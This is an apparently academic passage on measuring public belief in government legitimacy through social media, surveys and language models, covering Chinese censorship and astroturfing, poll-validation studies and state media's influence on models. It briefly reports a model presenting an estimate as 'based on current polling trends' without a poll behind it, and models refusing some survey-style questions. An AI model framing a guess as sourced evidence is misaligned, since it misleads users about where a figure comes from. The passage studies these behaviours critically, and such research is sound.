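People who know that officials read their posts have reasons to write differently, and critics may stop posting criticism. AFP's *'Watched the whole time'* (2022) reports that a man named Chen was soon caught up in the state's surveillance system after he ranted on WeChat that year about "simple-minded" traffic police who had given him a parking ticket. His case gives others a reason to keep such complaints to themselves, though we can't tell from it how many do.

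Qin and colleagues looked for evidence of this fear and found little. Of the users who had posted about conflicts or protests, about a third dropped out of the data within five more posts, compared with 38 percent of users overall. If the authorities had been closing these users' accounts on a large scale, more of them should have disappeared. Sensitive posts also did not come mainly from accounts with few posts, as they might have if people had been opening throwaway accounts.

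But these tests cover only people who were willing to post, and the data end in 2013, when Weibo was not yet fully enforcing its real-name rule. In the later survey by Chen and colleagues, most respondents said they censored themselves. Both findings could be right if people openly accuse village officials but stay silent about the Party leadership.

The posts fit that pattern. Qin and colleagues scored sentiment by subtracting negative words from positive ones. Posts naming Xi Jinping scored +0.88, while posts mentioning village Party secretaries scored −1.40. People may have thought well of Xi and badly of their local officials, but censorship and caution would produce the same gap.

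People who want help have an incentive to be as visible as possible. Many corruption posts appealed directly to the central government. One user addressed Xi and two other leaders, asked whether they read microblogs and demanded that they act "Right now!" Since a monitoring system's alarms may depend on keywords and reposts, petitioners also gain from using dramatic words and getting others to repost their complaints. There is good evidence that people appeal to the central government, but it is less certain that they exaggerate to set off alarms.

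A classifier might label an appeal to Xi as affirming his authority. But someone who denies his right to rule could write the same appeal, because they need only believe that he has the power to punish a corrupt mayor.

### What officials gain from a better score

Officials have their own reasons to distort the results. Ohlberg notes that a public opinion incident can damage an official's career. The Liucheng system was meant to rank the county's departments by how favourably the public saw them. A department near the bottom could raise its rank by improving its services, but also by removing criticism or adding praise.

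Some Chinese government bodies have sought to suppress the criticism they find online. In 2017, the national tax administration wanted its supplier to collect links to seriously negative posts so that it could ask the internet regulator to have them deleted. The traffic police in Lanzhou planned to use software that would recognise criticism and bury it under automatic replies and upvotes.

In 2019, the Beijing High People's Court asked for 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites that would appear to belong to people in 40 cities, along with software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour. If 10,000 citizens posted about the court in a day and 40 percent of them approved of it, two hours of favourable posts from this software would raise measured approval to 70 percent. The same year, the court asked for an AI system to predict public opinion from more than three years of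 past data. If that data included posts by the court's own commenters, the predictions would partly reflect those posts rather than public opinion.

The notices don't prove that officials acted because of a ranking, or that they used everything they ordered. But King and colleagues' leaked emails show workers claiming credit for fabricated posts, and Qin and colleagues found that provinces with a larger share of government-affiliated users on Weibo also tended to have a larger share of deleted posts, with a correlation of 0.7. In provinces with more official posting and more deletion, the public would look more content online than it is.

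Local officials could not silence everyone, at least in the early years. Qin and colleagues estimate that their data contained about 668,000 posts about specific corruption cases, written before the government took any action. They argue that the central government tolerated these posts because it wanted to know about abuses that local officials would hide. Tolerance also had a downside for the government. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same researchers found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from one city to another.

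### When complaints get answers

Monitoring can also make people more willing to speak honestly. MacroPolo's *How Beijing Embraces Public Opinion to Govern and Control* describes the Message Board for Local Leaders, where people in China can leave public messages for provincial and city leaders. If they see officials fixing problems that others have reported, they have a reason to report their own problems, and to describe them accurately so that officials fix the right thing.

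Some of the best evidence for this effect comes from *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017), which studied FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting problems such as potholes to local councils. People whose first report was successful were 57 percent more likely to submit another. Reporting a pothole in Britain carries no risk, though, so replies might do much less to encourage people who fear the police.

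The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has argued, using archives from communist Bulgaria, that people complained to the authorities when they trusted them to respond, and that a fall in complaints was a sign of lost trust. If so, an analyst who treats every complaint as evidence of lost legitimacy could mistake growing trust for falling legitimacy, or the reverse.

### Finding a strike is easier than measuring a belief

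An analyst can detect a strike at a taxi company from one driver's post, even if the other drivers write nothing or the one who posts is younger than the average citizen. But to estimate what share of the public accepts the government's right to rule, the analyst also needs to know about the people who write nothing.

Strikers also often want attention, and the authorities soon learn whether a warning of a strike was correct, so they can adjust the keywords. But if a monitoring company reports that 80 percent of a city accepts the Party's right to rule, no event soon afterward will show whether the estimate was wrong.

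Even the early warnings seem to weaken as the subject gets closer to the regime itself. Qin and colleagues read 1,000 posts containing strike keywords and found 183 about a current or coming strike. Among 1,000 posts with keywords for conflict with the authorities, they found only 12 about a current or coming event. They tested their alarm only on strikes and anti-Japan demonstrations, partly because censors were less likely to remove posts about those events.

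The small turnout in Chengdu shows how easily an official could confuse the two kinds of measurement. The government had detected a planned protest and then kept most people away. An official who saw only the few hundred demonstrators might have concluded that the city accepted the plant, or even the government's right to approve it, even though many objectors were at work or in school.

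## Comparing text scores with surveys and behaviour

No event will show whether a legitimacy score is right, so researchers have to compare it with other imperfect evidence, such as how people answer surveys, how they vote and whether they obey the institution.

### What a fair test needs

*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. Researchers usually check whether a score for belief in a court's authority correlates with answers to a survey question about that authority (*convergent validity*). The score should correlate less with answers about related things, such as approval of the government (*discriminant validity*). If it correlates more with approval of the president than with belief in the court's right to decide, it measures specific support.

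The text and the survey should also come from the same people, because two totals can match by accident. If an analyst wrongly lists 100 of 1,000 people as rejecting the court and another 100 as accepting it, the total is right although a fifth of the labels are wrong. The total becomes wrong once one kind of error is more common than the other.

The posts and survey answers should date from the same weeks, because a ruling made between the two can change people's minds. The analyst should also settle the method before seeing the survey results. Liu and Lee instead tried sixteen versions of their score and singled out the best.

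### Early tests against polls and elections

Some of the first comparisons looked encouraging. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, compared a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 with American telephone polls. For each day, they took the tweets containing a chosen word, such as "jobs", and calculated:

score = number of tweets with a positive word / number of tweets with a negative word

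The score for "jobs", averaged over 15 days, correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's daily poll of confidence in the economy. The score for "obama" correlated almost as strongly with Barack Obama's approval rating in 2009.

The correlation with Gallup's poll depended heavily on the word chosen. It fell to 0.10 when "job" replaced "jobs", and to 0.07 with "economy". An analyst who had to choose one word in advance could easily have chosen "economy" and concluded that tweets don't track the poll. The score for "obama" correlated at −0.08 with his support in the 2008 election polls.

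The approval result is also limited evidence, because Obama's rating fell for most of 2009 and would have correlated with anything else that fell that year. In a harder test, O'Connor and colleagues used tweets to forecast Gallup's economic poll a month ahead, and the forecasts correlated at 0.775 with the actual results. Forecasts based only on the poll's own earlier values reached 0.804, and adding the tweets raised this only slightly, to 0.810.

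Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, ignored tone when they compared tweets with election results. They collected 104,003 tweets that mentioned German parties or politicians before the 2009 federal election and used each party's share of the mentions to forecast its share of the vote. The average error was 1.65 percentage points, not much worse than the polls. This was surprising, since 4 percent of the users had written more than 40 percent of the messages.

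Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same six parties and dates, they got a similar average error of 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, a small party with many supporters online. It received 34.8 percent of the mentions but only 2.1 percent of the votes cast for the seven parties, and the average error rose to more than 9 points.

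The error also depended on the dates of collection. Tumasjan and colleagues had stopped collecting tweets eight days before the election, without saying why. Continuing until election day raised the error in the replication from 1.51 to 2.13 points, even with the Pirates excluded. Using only the last three days of the original period raised it to 3.34.

The replication is strong evidence against counting mentions, because the method gives no rule for deciding which parties to leave out, although Tumasjan and colleagues stood by their conclusions in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012). One could leave out the Pirates because everyone knew they would not enter parliament, but that knowledge came at least partly from polls, so a method that relies on it can't replace polls.

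The computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello's simple analysis of tweets about the 2008 US election greatly overestimated Obama's victory. In a 2012 review of the field, he wrote that he had found no paper that predicted an election before it took place. Cerina later did this by publishing his PoSSUM polls during the 2024 campaign.

A legitimacy score could go wrong the way the German forecast did. A small movement that denies the state's authority may post far more about it than the millions who accept it.

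### The same people's posts and survey answers

While election studies compare totals, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares individuals' tweets with their own survey answers. It uses a large American survey that ran repeatedly in 2020 and early 2021 and invited respondents to give their Twitter names, which 14 percent did.

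The researchers analysed 1,372 tweets that 1,129 of these people had posted about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns or COVID-19 vaccines. Two of the researchers judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. They used no classifier, but one that reproduced their labels perfectly would disagree with the survey wherever those labels did.

Some labels were more reliable than others. Excluding people whose survey answers were neutral, more than 90 percent of those labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had said the same in the survey. But about 30 percent of those labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer, as had about a quarter of those labelled anti-Trump.

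These error rates depend partly on how the team chose the tweets. The team tried to draw equal numbers from supporters, opponents and neutral people, although vaccine supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one in the survey. If the tweets had matched the survey's proportions, a smaller share of the pro-vaccine labels would presumably have been wrong.

The readers almost never identified people who were neutral in the survey, although 44 percent of respondents were neutral about vaccines and 37 percent about lockdowns. This could be a serious problem for measuring legitimacy, because many people have no firm view of a court's right to decide, and their posts might make them look more certain than they are.

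Joseph and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatches:

- **Timing.** Most of the survey answers about masks came from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets came later, after masks had become a partisan issue. Many vaccine tweets were by people who had just been vaccinated, including some who had earlier told the survey they wouldn't be.
- **Different concepts.** A parent who complained about teaching children at home might still support lockdowns, much as a citizen can hate a ruling and accept the court's authority.
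- **Errors by readers and respondents.** Where the tweet labels and the survey disagreed, the labels consistently leaned towards the liberal side. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, so some conservatives may have been less frank there than in the survey.

Changes of mind can't fully explain why people's tweets and survey answers disagree. The same person's answers in two survey waves agreed with each other more often than a tweet agreed with a survey answer, however long the gap between them.

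Joseph and colleagues also found that people seemed to tweet only once they had made up their minds, whereas a survey also reached them while they were still deciding. A text score may therefore miss the period when people begin to doubt an institution. This casts doubt on one of the main arguments for using posts, that they reveal changes of opinion quickly.

Researchers have since linked more surveys to respondents' social media accounts. Digisurvor, a research project, describes six datasets from national elections in five countries between 2020 and 2024, each with 5,000 to 6,000 survey respondents. It warns that some people are more likely than others to agree to have their accounts linked. Appel and Haas (2024) note in *@Who?* that linked studies typically don't address whether asking for account names introduces errors. Asking probably would introduce errors in a study of legitimacy,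 because people who deny the government's right to rule have good reason not to tell a pollster which accounts are theirs.

A newer French study, *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure* (Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti, 2026), is much larger but does not link individual X users to survey respondents. It compares 978,050 users who followed members of parliament with 1,417 respondents to the European Social Survey. It infers the users' positions from the accounts they followed, not from what they wrote.

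One of the eight attitudes studied was distrust of politicians, which is closer to legitimacy than most of the others. The distance between X users and the public was below 0.1 for distrust of politicians and above 0.4 for views on gay rights, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (opposite extremes). X users as a whole can therefore resemble the public on one question and differ greatly on another.

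The relationships between attitudes were less similar. Among X users, distrust of politicians and hostility to the EU correlated at 0.97, while no pair of attitudes in the survey correlated above 0.41. Some of this difference may come from inferring every attitude from the same list of followed accounts. Such data could therefore mislead researchers studying why people distrust politicians, even if the overall level of distrust looks right.

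### Repeatable scores that disagree with a survey

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina ran a similar test of a language model using the European Commission's AI consultation. The model's ratings barely changed between runs, but their correlation with the same respondents' survey answers was only 0.03 to 0.18.

The consultation had three rounds between February 2020 and April 2021. It produced 857 submissions, of which 348 came with survey answers. The topics were safety, rights and explainability (people's ability to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions).

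The ratings also failed to separate the three topics. The model's rating for rights correlated at 0.177 with the survey answer on rights and at 0.162 with the answer on explainability, so it may have been measuring a general tone of worry. The differences between the model's ratings and individual respondents' survey answers were also large. The range that should contain about 95 percent of these differences extended roughly 4 points either side of the average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

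Part of the problem was that the prompt told the model to rate how prominent a concern was in the text, rather than how strongly it was held. The model also had to give 0 if a submission didn't mention a topic, so a hospital that was extremely worried about safety but wrote only about data protection would get 5 in the survey and 0 from its text.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it examples. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16, which they take as a sign that better prompts alone won't solve the problem. They are probably right, but this test isn't enough to show it, because the revised prompt still required a 0 for any topic the text left out and still tied high ratings to explicit demands and central themes. A prompt that lets the model answer "can't tell" would be worth trying.

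The gap between text and survey differed between groups. The researchers put both measures on a common scale, so that a positive gap means a group sounded more worried in its submissions, relative to other respondents, than it did in the survey. The results for six of the groups were:

| Group | Number | Average gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 38 | +1.00 | 0.68 to 1.33 |
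| NGOs | 65 | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Academics | 48 | −0.20 | −0.52 to 0.11 |
| EU citizens | 26 | −0.22 | −0.78 to 0.34 |
| Public authorities | 15 | −0.70 | −1.32 to −0.07 |
| Trade unions | 8 | −0.79 | −1.72 to 0.15 |

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina argue that the gap is information about how people speak in public. Business associations may stress the risks of AI to please their readers, and public authorities may play them down to avoid seeming alarmist. Organisations that can talk to officials in private may also feel less need to make their case in public. The study can't show which explanation is right, and the groups may simply have different writing habits.

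This interpretation of the gap is useful, but it implies that the text scores measure how organisations present their worries to the Commission rather than how worried they are. Researchers should therefore not use the scores in place of the survey to measure worry. They can use them to study how organisations present their worries, after checking that the model rates emphasis correctly.

The study is only indirect evidence about public belief in legitimacy. It covers one consultation and one model, and most of the respondents were organisations with staff who write such documents for a living. With only 26 citizens, it can't show whether ordinary people's texts would match their answers any better than organisations' texts do. Citizens have fewer audiences to please, but they also write less, so a model would have less text to analyse.

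### When the survey is wrong

When a text score and a survey disagree, the survey may be wrong. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, warn that refusals put polls at growing risk of bias. List experiments also suggest that many people under repressive governments give false answers in surveys.

Even honest people can misreport their own behaviour. Pew Research Center's *What Twitter users say versus what they do* compared users' survey answers with their Twitter accounts. Answers about follower numbers matched the accounts well, but some people who had posted political content did not recall doing so, or perhaps did not think of it as political.

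Respondents to online surveys can now get a chatbot to answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined a survey about drones and privacy. On six of nine opinion questions, respondents whom the researchers suspected of using a language model answered significantly differently from the others. For example, they said they were more comfortable with having their image captured in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers could not tell whether a model had chosen these answers or careless people had clicked at random.

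Pollsters can't simply delete every suspicious response. Software flagged 11 of the 390 people in Wang and colleagues' self-censorship survey as possible bots, but the team checked them by hand and kept them all.

Random errors in a survey weaken its correlation with a text score. If a measure's *reliability* is the share of its variation that doesn't come from random error, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of text score × reliability of survey answer)

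This formula can show whether noise in a survey plausibly explains a low correlation. Suppose that the true correlation between concern in the AI consultation texts and concern among the respondents was 0.8, and that the text ratings had a reliability of 0.99. To reduce the observed correlation to 0.18, the survey's reliability would have to be about 0.05, meaning that 95 percent of the variation in its answers would be noise. That is hard to believe, and it is much more likely that the texts and the survey captured different things.

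The formula doesn't cover errors that the text and the survey share. If the same fear leads people to praise the government both in posts and to pollsters, the two measures will agree and both will be wrong. This could also happen if people used the same chatbot to write their posts and answer surveys. Agreement is more convincing when the text and the survey have different weaknesses, as an anonymous forum and a face-to-face interview do.

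### What behaviour can settle

Behaviour is an attractive check because people usually have to give up money or time to pay a tax or join a protest, whereas they can lie to a pollster without giving up anything. But people obey for many reasons besides believing that an institution has the right to command them.

In their survey, Joseph and colleagues classed people as pro-mask if they said they were closely following the advice to wear a mask. Some of those people probably wore masks only because shops required it or because their neighbours would have stared. Inferring belief in the health ministry's authority from mask-wearing would be a bigger mistake of the same kind.

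Tax payments are an equally ambiguous sign of belief in a government's legitimacy. If employers deduct income tax before they pay wages, an employee who thinks the government is illegitimate still pays in full. A self-employed plumber can hide some income, so the amount he declares is better evidence of his attitude, but it also depends on how likely he thinks an audit is.

Protest turnout can make belief in a government's legitimacy look weaker or stronger than it is. People who march against a pension cut may accept the government's right to make it, and may be marching because they expect the government to listen. A low turnout, as in Chengdu, is weak evidence of acceptance if fear or the authorities kept opponents away.

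Behaviour is most informative when someone obeys a decision she dislikes and could safely ignore. For example, a court might order 200 town councils to pay compensation but have no way to make them. If 180 pay, fear of punishment can't easily explain it, although concern for reputation might. If most refuse, the court has a problem with its authority over the councils, regardless of what people post about it. Either result would be evidence about councillors rather than the public.

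Researchers can also ask whether a text score helps to predict behaviour once they account for other motives:

compliance = baseline + *a* × legitimacy score + *b* × perceived risk of punishment + *c* × approval of the government

If *a* is close to zero, the score adds almost nothing to what fear and approval already explain. It might still measure a real belief that rarely affects what people do. Gilley, who treats attitudes and behaviour as separate components of legitimacy, would accept this possibility, but Seligson and Booth would not. They disagree about what "legitimacy" should mean, so no behavioural test can settle the matter.

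### Combining a small survey with a large amount of text

An analyst can combine text with surveys. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random survey to correct predictions made from a large amount of text.

Suppose a platform has a million users in a country, and a model reads each person's posts and predicts whether they trust the courts. It predicts that 58 percent do. A pollster then interviews 500 of these users, chosen at random. The model predicts that 57 percent of the 500 trust the courts, but only 49 percent say they do. The corrected estimate is:

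estimate = average prediction for everyone + (average survey answer − average prediction among those surveyed)

estimate = 58 + (49 − 57) = 50 percent

The model predicted that 57 percent of the 500 people surveyed would report trust, but only 49 percent did. The model was therefore 8 points too high, so the analyst subtracts 8 points from its prediction of 58 percent for all users, which gives 50 percent. This estimate is 1 point above the survey result because the model predicted slightly less trust among the 500 people than among users as a whole.

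The text covers a million people, but the correction depends on only 500, and they set the margin of error. With the survey alone, the estimate would be 49 percent, give or take 4.4 points. The margin for the corrected estimate depends on how many of the 500 the model misjudges:

| Share of the 500 that the model misjudges | Margin of error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 points |
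| 20% | 3.9 points |
| 30% | 4.7 points |

If the model is wrong about 30 percent of people, the corrected estimate is less precise than the survey on its own. Running the model on the posts of a hundred million people instead of one million would barely change the margin of error. To halve it, the pollster would have to interview four times as many people.

A refinement of the method protects against bad predictions by giving them less weight when they match the survey poorly. If the predictions correlate with the survey answers at *r*, and the text covers far more people than the survey, the combination is about as precise as a survey with this many interviews:

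equivalent interviews = actual interviews / (1 − *r*²)

If text scores have a correlation of 0.8 with survey answers, combining them with 500 interviews is about as informative as conducting 1,390 interviews, which could save a pollster a lot of money. At 0.18, the best result in the AI consultation, the combination is equivalent to about 517 interviews. At 0.03, the gain is less than one interview.

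The method can't correct for people it leaves out, so the estimate in this example describes only the platform's users, not all adults. To cover all adults, the analyst would need predictions for people who post nothing, perhaps based on their age and region, and the pollster would have to interview some of them too. If critics refuse the interview more often than supporters, the correction will be biased, as any survey result would be.

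Correcting the model's estimates for smaller groups requires interviews from each group. If the 500 people are spread evenly over ten regions and the model misjudges 20 percent of them, the correction for each region has a margin of error of about 12 points. Corrections also go out of date as the model's error rates change. The analyst could repeat the survey six months later and compare the two corrections, but with 500 people each time, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a small change in the model's bias would go unnoticed.

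False survey answers are a bigger problem, because the method treats them as true. If fear had led 74 percent of the 500 to say they trusted the courts, the same formula would give 58 + (74 − 57) = 75 percent. A list experiment could give a less biased average for the 500, but its margin of error is much wider than a direct question's, which would also widen the margin of the corrected estimate.

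## Asking a language model directly

The methods described so far all need posts, interviews or both. A large language model seems to offer a shortcut, because it will often give a number when asked what share of a country's adults accept the constitutional court's authority. The number's reliability depends on the text it is based on, which varies with how people ask the question.

### Three ways to ask

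The simplest way is to ask the model what percentage of the public considers the court legitimate. If pollsters have often asked about the court and the model's training text included their results, the answer may be close to a published poll. If not, the model has to extrapolate from other polls and from what commentators have written about the court. It may not be clear from the reply whether the model extrapolated. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from September 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42 percent of voters would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris and introduced the figure with "Based on current polling trends". Such phrases are common in election coverage, so the wording doesn't show that the figure came from a recent poll.

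A researcher can instead use the model to generate synthetic respondents. The prompt describes, say, a 45-year-old woman in a small town who votes for the opposition, and the model answers the survey question as she might. The researcher repeats this for a thousand invented people who match the census, then counts the answers. These answers come from links in the training text between kinds of people and opinions. Some of those links reflect real surveys, and others are stereotypes. (PoSSUM worked differently, because its model read real users' posts.)

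The third way is to let the model search the web before it answers. The search can find recent polls but also propaganda.

The three methods can give very different answers. Suppose a survey two years ago found that 70 percent of adults accepted the court's authority, and last month the court annulled an election. A direct question might produce a figure near 70. Synthetic respondents might split along party lines and produce 52, the government's share of the vote. A model that searches might find a week of angry headlines and produce 35. None of these estimates would include answers citizens had given since the ruling.

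### The case for asking a model

In an early version of the idea, *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), Eric Chu and colleagues adapted language models to online news, television or radio, then compared their answers with American surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The models' answers helped predict the survey results, especially for people who followed the media closely. This is also a warning, because a model trained on state television might show what a loyal viewer would think of the government, but not how many viewers are loyal.

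Synthetic respondents also did well in early tests. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey. Its answers correlated with the survey's at 0.90 to 0.94.

More recent work suggests that asking for the whole distribution of answers is better than simulating individuals. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict how 20 demographic groups had answered 84 policy questions in a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, they asked once for the group's percentages and twenty times for one member's answer. Asking for percentages came closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of cases. The simulated individuals' answers also varied far too little, and the average error in their spread was about ten times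 as large as with the percentages.

This is good evidence about which method to prefer, but weaker evidence that either is good enough. The survey results came out in March 2023 and the model's training text runs to October, so that text may include summaries of them. The prompts also gave each group's ideology, from very liberal to very conservative, which predicts views on guns or taxes well but probably predicts less well whether people accept a decision they dislike.

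Models can sometimes also identify the strongest predictor of an attitude. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) ranked the characteristics that best predicted one survey outcome. Trust in EU institutions came first for real people and for the synthetic respondents generated by four models. But contact with AI and similar technology at work ranked second for real people and between seventh and twelfth for the synthetic respondents. An analyst who relied on the models would have missed a strong influence that comes from daily life rather than political argument.

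### Harris, Trump and the missing movement

Parikh and colleagues tested direct questions during the 2024 US election campaign. They took models' near-daily predictions of how voters would answer an exit-poll question about each candidate and compared them with five conventional polls from July to October.

All nine model versions that gave usable figures for Harris overstated her favourability, by 10 to 40 points. Polls showed opinion of her close to evenly split, but the median prediction was about 60 percent favourable, and GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll the researchers used.

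Web access did not reliably help. One of the two most accurate versions for Harris had it, but across the models it made answers change more often without removing the bias. Many models gave the same figure for days at a time, and GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed. A model whose answers rarely or never change can't show whether a court has lost public acceptance since a ruling.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompt was about voters after the election, whereas all the polls took place before it and some covered all adults. These differences might explain a few points but not 30. Some models also refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump, so the results describe only the models that gave figures.

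Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models did better on Trump because they had a decade of coverage to learn from, whereas Harris had only recently become the candidate. If so, a model might do reasonably well on the US Supreme Court, which pollsters have asked about for decades, and badly on an electoral commission that opened last year.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models were trained on text about the campaign and its result, so a fair test of them needs a new election, as with PoSSUM.

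### Simulated publics are too orderly

Newer models have not solved the problem with synthetic respondents. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. One survey asked Americans 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. In the table, 1 means that the simulated public matched the real one:

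| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026, gave the answers furthest from those of real people on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all of a person's questions at once and could keep the answers consistent. The researchers also tested it on only this survey. Still, the result does not support the hope that making models larger will be enough to fix the problem.

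This error is especially damaging to estimates of legitimacy. Suppose 55 percent of adults support the government and the rest oppose it. If 80 percent of supporters and 50 percent of opponents accept the court's authority, the national figure is 66.5 percent. A model that exaggerates the partisan divide might put those shares at 98 and 10 percent and report 58.4 percent. The total is only about 8 points too low, but the model misses four-fifths of the opponents who accept the court's authority. Their acceptance shows that this authority doesn't depend on support for the government.

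Making the answers more random weakens the false correlations but also makes the answers less consistent when the questions are repeated. When Bang and colleagues tried such remedies on Qwen, the simulated people were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. An analyst who surveyed the simulated people twice would greatly overestimate how much opinion had changed.

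Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each invented person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with their own party. With consistency held near the human level, their method reproduced the correlations between answers better than every alternative in six tests on the two open models. The method only partly helped GPT-6.1-Sol. It also adjusts the answers to match a real survey's totals, so it can add detail to a survey but can't replace one.

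A model can also get the national figure right and the groups wrong. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, compared models with answers to the World Values Survey on happiness, ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They combined three scores, each from 0 to 1:

population fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

Accuracy is how close the model comes to each group's answers. Adaptability is whether the model's answers differ between groups by the right amount, and structure is whether it assigns those differences to the right groups. If 70 percent of northerners and 30 percent of southerners trust the courts, a model that swaps the two figures gets the size of the difference right but attributes the higher trust to the wrong region.

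Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, median accuracy was about 0.83 but median structure was about 0.06. Even with perfect adaptability, those two values would give a fidelity of only 0.37. Further training on Mexican survey data brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's but did not improve how they represented differences between Mexicans. The recent GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for only four of the 164 combinations, so the medians are weak evidence of how it performs.

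### State media in the training text

A language model simulating the Mexican or American public at least draws on text from countries with a fairly open press. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of what happens in countries without one.

The first study looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. The researchers compared CulturaX's Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. They found long overlaps in wording in 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

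The matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the matching documents were still 12 times as common. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

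Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state media text. The researchers gave them the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

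To test cause and effect in the third study, the researchers trained Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, further on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that "China is a democratic country".

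This experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of a commercial model. The experiment used a small model and added the state text last, when new text tends to have the most influence.

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In each family, the larger model had the higher figure. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions that people had asked a chatbot or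 posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's media, the more the local-language answers favoured its rulers compared with the English ones. In the freest countries, the answers differed little or the local-language ones were more critical.

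The sixth study shows only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from free ones in many other ways. But the six studies support each other, and state control of the media is the most plausible single explanation for all their results. The researchers repeated the main audits on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held. The results for some of these models are less complete because the accompanying *Cross-National Audit* leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions.

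Governments can also pressure developers directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99 percent of the questions, in both languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's political answers depend on its region of origin, so an estimate from one model needs checking against models from other countries.

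### The state's account of its own popularity

Official media in controlled systems often describe the government as popular. A model trained on much of this text and little open criticism may therefore repeat the state's account when asked what the public thinks. This is an inference from the results of Waight and colleagues, who measured how favourable the models' answers were to the government, not how much public support the models estimated.

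Published polls may not correct the error, because direct questions in China seem to overstate support for Xi. A model trained on many reports of such polls and few of list experiments could give an inflated figure and cite a real survey for it. Researchers could test this by asking models for Xi's support in Chinese and English and comparing the answers with the list experiments. A large gap between the languages would suggest that at least one answer is wrong, but similar answers could both be inflated if they matched the direct polls.

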